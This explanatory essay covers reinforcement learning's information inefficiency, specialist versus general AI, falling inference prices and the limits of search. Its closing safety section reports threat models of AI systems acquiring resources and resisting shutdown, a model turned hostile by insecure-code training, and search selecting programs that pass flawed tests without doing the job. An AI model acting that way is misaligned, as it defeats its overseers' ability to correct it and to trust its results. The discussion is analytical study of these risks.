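Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a theory about why reinforcement learning might produce narrow skills. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information a model can receive from each stage of its training.

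When a model learns to predict text, every token gives it feedback. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the preceding text makes most tokens fairly predictable, so for most of training each token supplies only about 3 bits of new information.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail verifier, the model gets one result per attempt, however long the attempt was. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

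−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail attempt provides 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50 percent, and less otherwise. At a success rate of 1 percent or 99 percent, it provides only 0.08 bits. A model therefore learns as little from attempting a problem it has nearly mastered as from attempting a very hard one, so going from good to very reliable takes many attempts.

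| Training | Tokens per result | Most information from a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 1 | About 3,000,000 bits |
| Pass-or-fail, short attempts | 10,000 | 100 bits |
| Pass-or-fail, long attempts | 1,000,000 | 1 bit |

Ord thinks this shortage affects breadth more than depth. Text training covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice, so a higher score in one usually meant improvement in others. Reinforcement learning covers the tasks developers select. He predicted that models would keep improving rapidly at those tasks but would surprise their makers less often with abilities nobody had trained.

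He lists several weaknesses in his argument. The figures are ceilings, and a model may learn much less than the ceiling from text. Some of what it learns is nearly useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas success at a task is always relevant to that task. Developers can also raise the ceiling by giving partial credit. AlphaGo Zero avoided the limit in another way, by learning from its search at every position as well as from who won.

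The experiments on transfer count against Ord's theory more directly. A model that imitates written solutions receives feedback on every token, so it should gain far more information, and by his reasoning more breadth, than a model that receives only pass-or-fail results. But in Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, imitation harmed performance outside mathematics more than reinforcement learning did, so the number of bits a model receives is evidently a poor guide to how broadly its training generalizes.

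Ord's forecast may still be right for other reasons, and progress remains uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These gaps are small, though, and a model can lead in one field without being weak in another.

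In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning training produces the same gain as 100 times more computation spent while answering.

*How well does RL scale?* considers how much reinforcement learning would match the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more text-training computation. It assumes that 1,000 times more computation while answering would bring a similar gain. It estimates that reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten, or a million times more computation, for one such jump, and calls this "breathtakingly inefficient".

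The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. Jones's measurements in Hex, one of the sources Ord cites, imply a factor of 15², or 225, instead of 1,000. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million.

The shortage of information can't fully explain such poor scaling either. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computation at every stage, its gains would start later, but each further tenfold increase in computation would bring the same improvement as before. For that improvement to shrink, the multiple has to grow during training. It does grow to some extent, because models write longer attempts as they improve.

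### Specialists that learn quickly

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject general intelligence as a goal. They argue that people are specialists too, shaped by evolution for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

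Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have only enough time and memory to handle a tiny fraction of possible problems.

One proposal is to judge an AI system by how quickly it learns new and useful tasks. Its proponents favor world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan before it acts, but they are open to other designs. They also accept Sutton's lesson, and expect that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes. But they think the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

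Goldfeder and colleagues mainly argue that resources are finite, so a system that spreads its effort over more tasks has less for each, and that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. This argument isn't decisive because tasks often have something in common, as they acknowledge. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, mixed training usually did no worse than practice in a single domain. DeepMind's general model also beat the specialist AlphaProof's result at the Mathematical Olympiad, although a year later and on different problems. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that a successful general model contains specialist parts, but that would make their claim hard to test.

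They also repeat an older argument of LeCun's, that language models can't sustain long chains of reasoning because errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of being a fatal error, n tokens are all correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With an average of one error per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token text has a 37 percent chance of having no errors, and a 10,000-token text has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

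The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 13 million tokens each. Even at one fatal error per million tokens, the formula would give an agent less than one chance in 400,000 of producing that much text without a fatal error. But models can reread their reasoning, run tests and discard what fails, so length alone does not make them fail.

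Astra's success at planning with explicit rules partly supports LeCun's preference for world models. But a language model did this planning in its written notes, which weakens the case that such planning needs a new design.

### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold each year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold drop, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. The price of scoring 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1 fell even faster, about 400-fold in eleven months, though part of that drop may have come from developers training on similar puzzles.

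The most ambitious runs have become more expensive, and the Navier–Stokes proof used computation worth an estimated $6 million to $10 million. Ord argues that such costs will persist because reinforcement learning mainly helps models make good use of longer outputs. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, long outputs add a cost every time the model answers.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts his framing as useful but objects that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly and that data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited.

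Both sides can be right because they are describing different customers. Someone who wants last year's best performance pays less for it each year, while someone who wants the best available may pay more. If Gundlach's rate applied to the Navier–Stokes run, the same run would cost between $6,000 and $80,000 in three years, but by then companies would probably be spending millions on harder problems. Heavy search may therefore remain normal for the hardest problems models can solve, even as they stop needing it for each problem they master. However, only part of the fall in price comes from less search, since cheaper chips can do the same amount of search for less money.

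### Limits that would remain

Some searches would still take a lot of computation for any system. According to the theory of search, a randomly chosen key has no pattern to exploit, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite proofs that planning is intractable in the worst case. Real planning problems are usually much easier because they have structure that a good planner can use.

When nobody can check the answers to a problem, more attempts produce more proposals but no way to pick the best, and training that depends on a verifier can't start. For example, a model might propose a thousand pension reforms whose effects will appear in forty years. Better knowledge sometimes provides a substitute for checking the answer directly. Doctors treat high blood pressure without waiting to see who has a stroke, because earlier research connected the two. Proof checkers such as Lean can also verify arguments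 that people can't follow. More problems can therefore become checkable, but someone has to show how each substitute relates to what people care about.

Physical experiments impose delays that more computation cannot remove. A plant breeder who can test 20 varieties per year needs 50 years to test 1,000. If a model narrows the list to 40, the work takes two years, but each growing season is still as long as before. A simulation could save more time only if researchers already understood the plants well enough to write one.

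### Consequences for safety

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. They worried that a machine that far exceeded people in this ability could reshape the world to suit its goals, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. On this view, poor transfer protects people. Deep Blue could not have resisted being switched off, because its search covered only chess moves.

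A system that optimizes well in only one domain might be safer than a general one. If Ord is right that new abilities will mostly appear where developers train them, dangerous abilities should also be less likely to surprise developers. But a narrow system can still do great harm if its domain is, say, designing viruses. A harmful tendency can also spread to other domains even where a skill might not, as it did in the experiment where training a model on insecure code made it hostile in ordinary conversation.

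Heavy search carries its own risk when the verifier is flawed. Suppose one in a million candidate programs does a job properly, while one in 10,000 passes the tests without doing the job. A system that tries candidates blindly and keeps the first to pass will choose a bad program about 99 percent of the time. More searching doesn't help, because bad programs that pass are a hundred times as common as good ones. Better tests would help, and so would a heuristic that favors programs that do the job, but that heuristic would also make the system more capable.

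Sutskever imagines a future system as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Patel pointed out that if copies of such a system learned different jobs and combined what they had learned, the result would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own design. Sutskever thinks the danger of advanced AI is its power, and he now favors releasing it gradually so that people can see what it does. Today's agents mostly can't pool their experience, which wastes a lot of work but also keeps many mistakes from spreading. If developers make pooling possible, a bad lesson learned by one copy could reach all the others.
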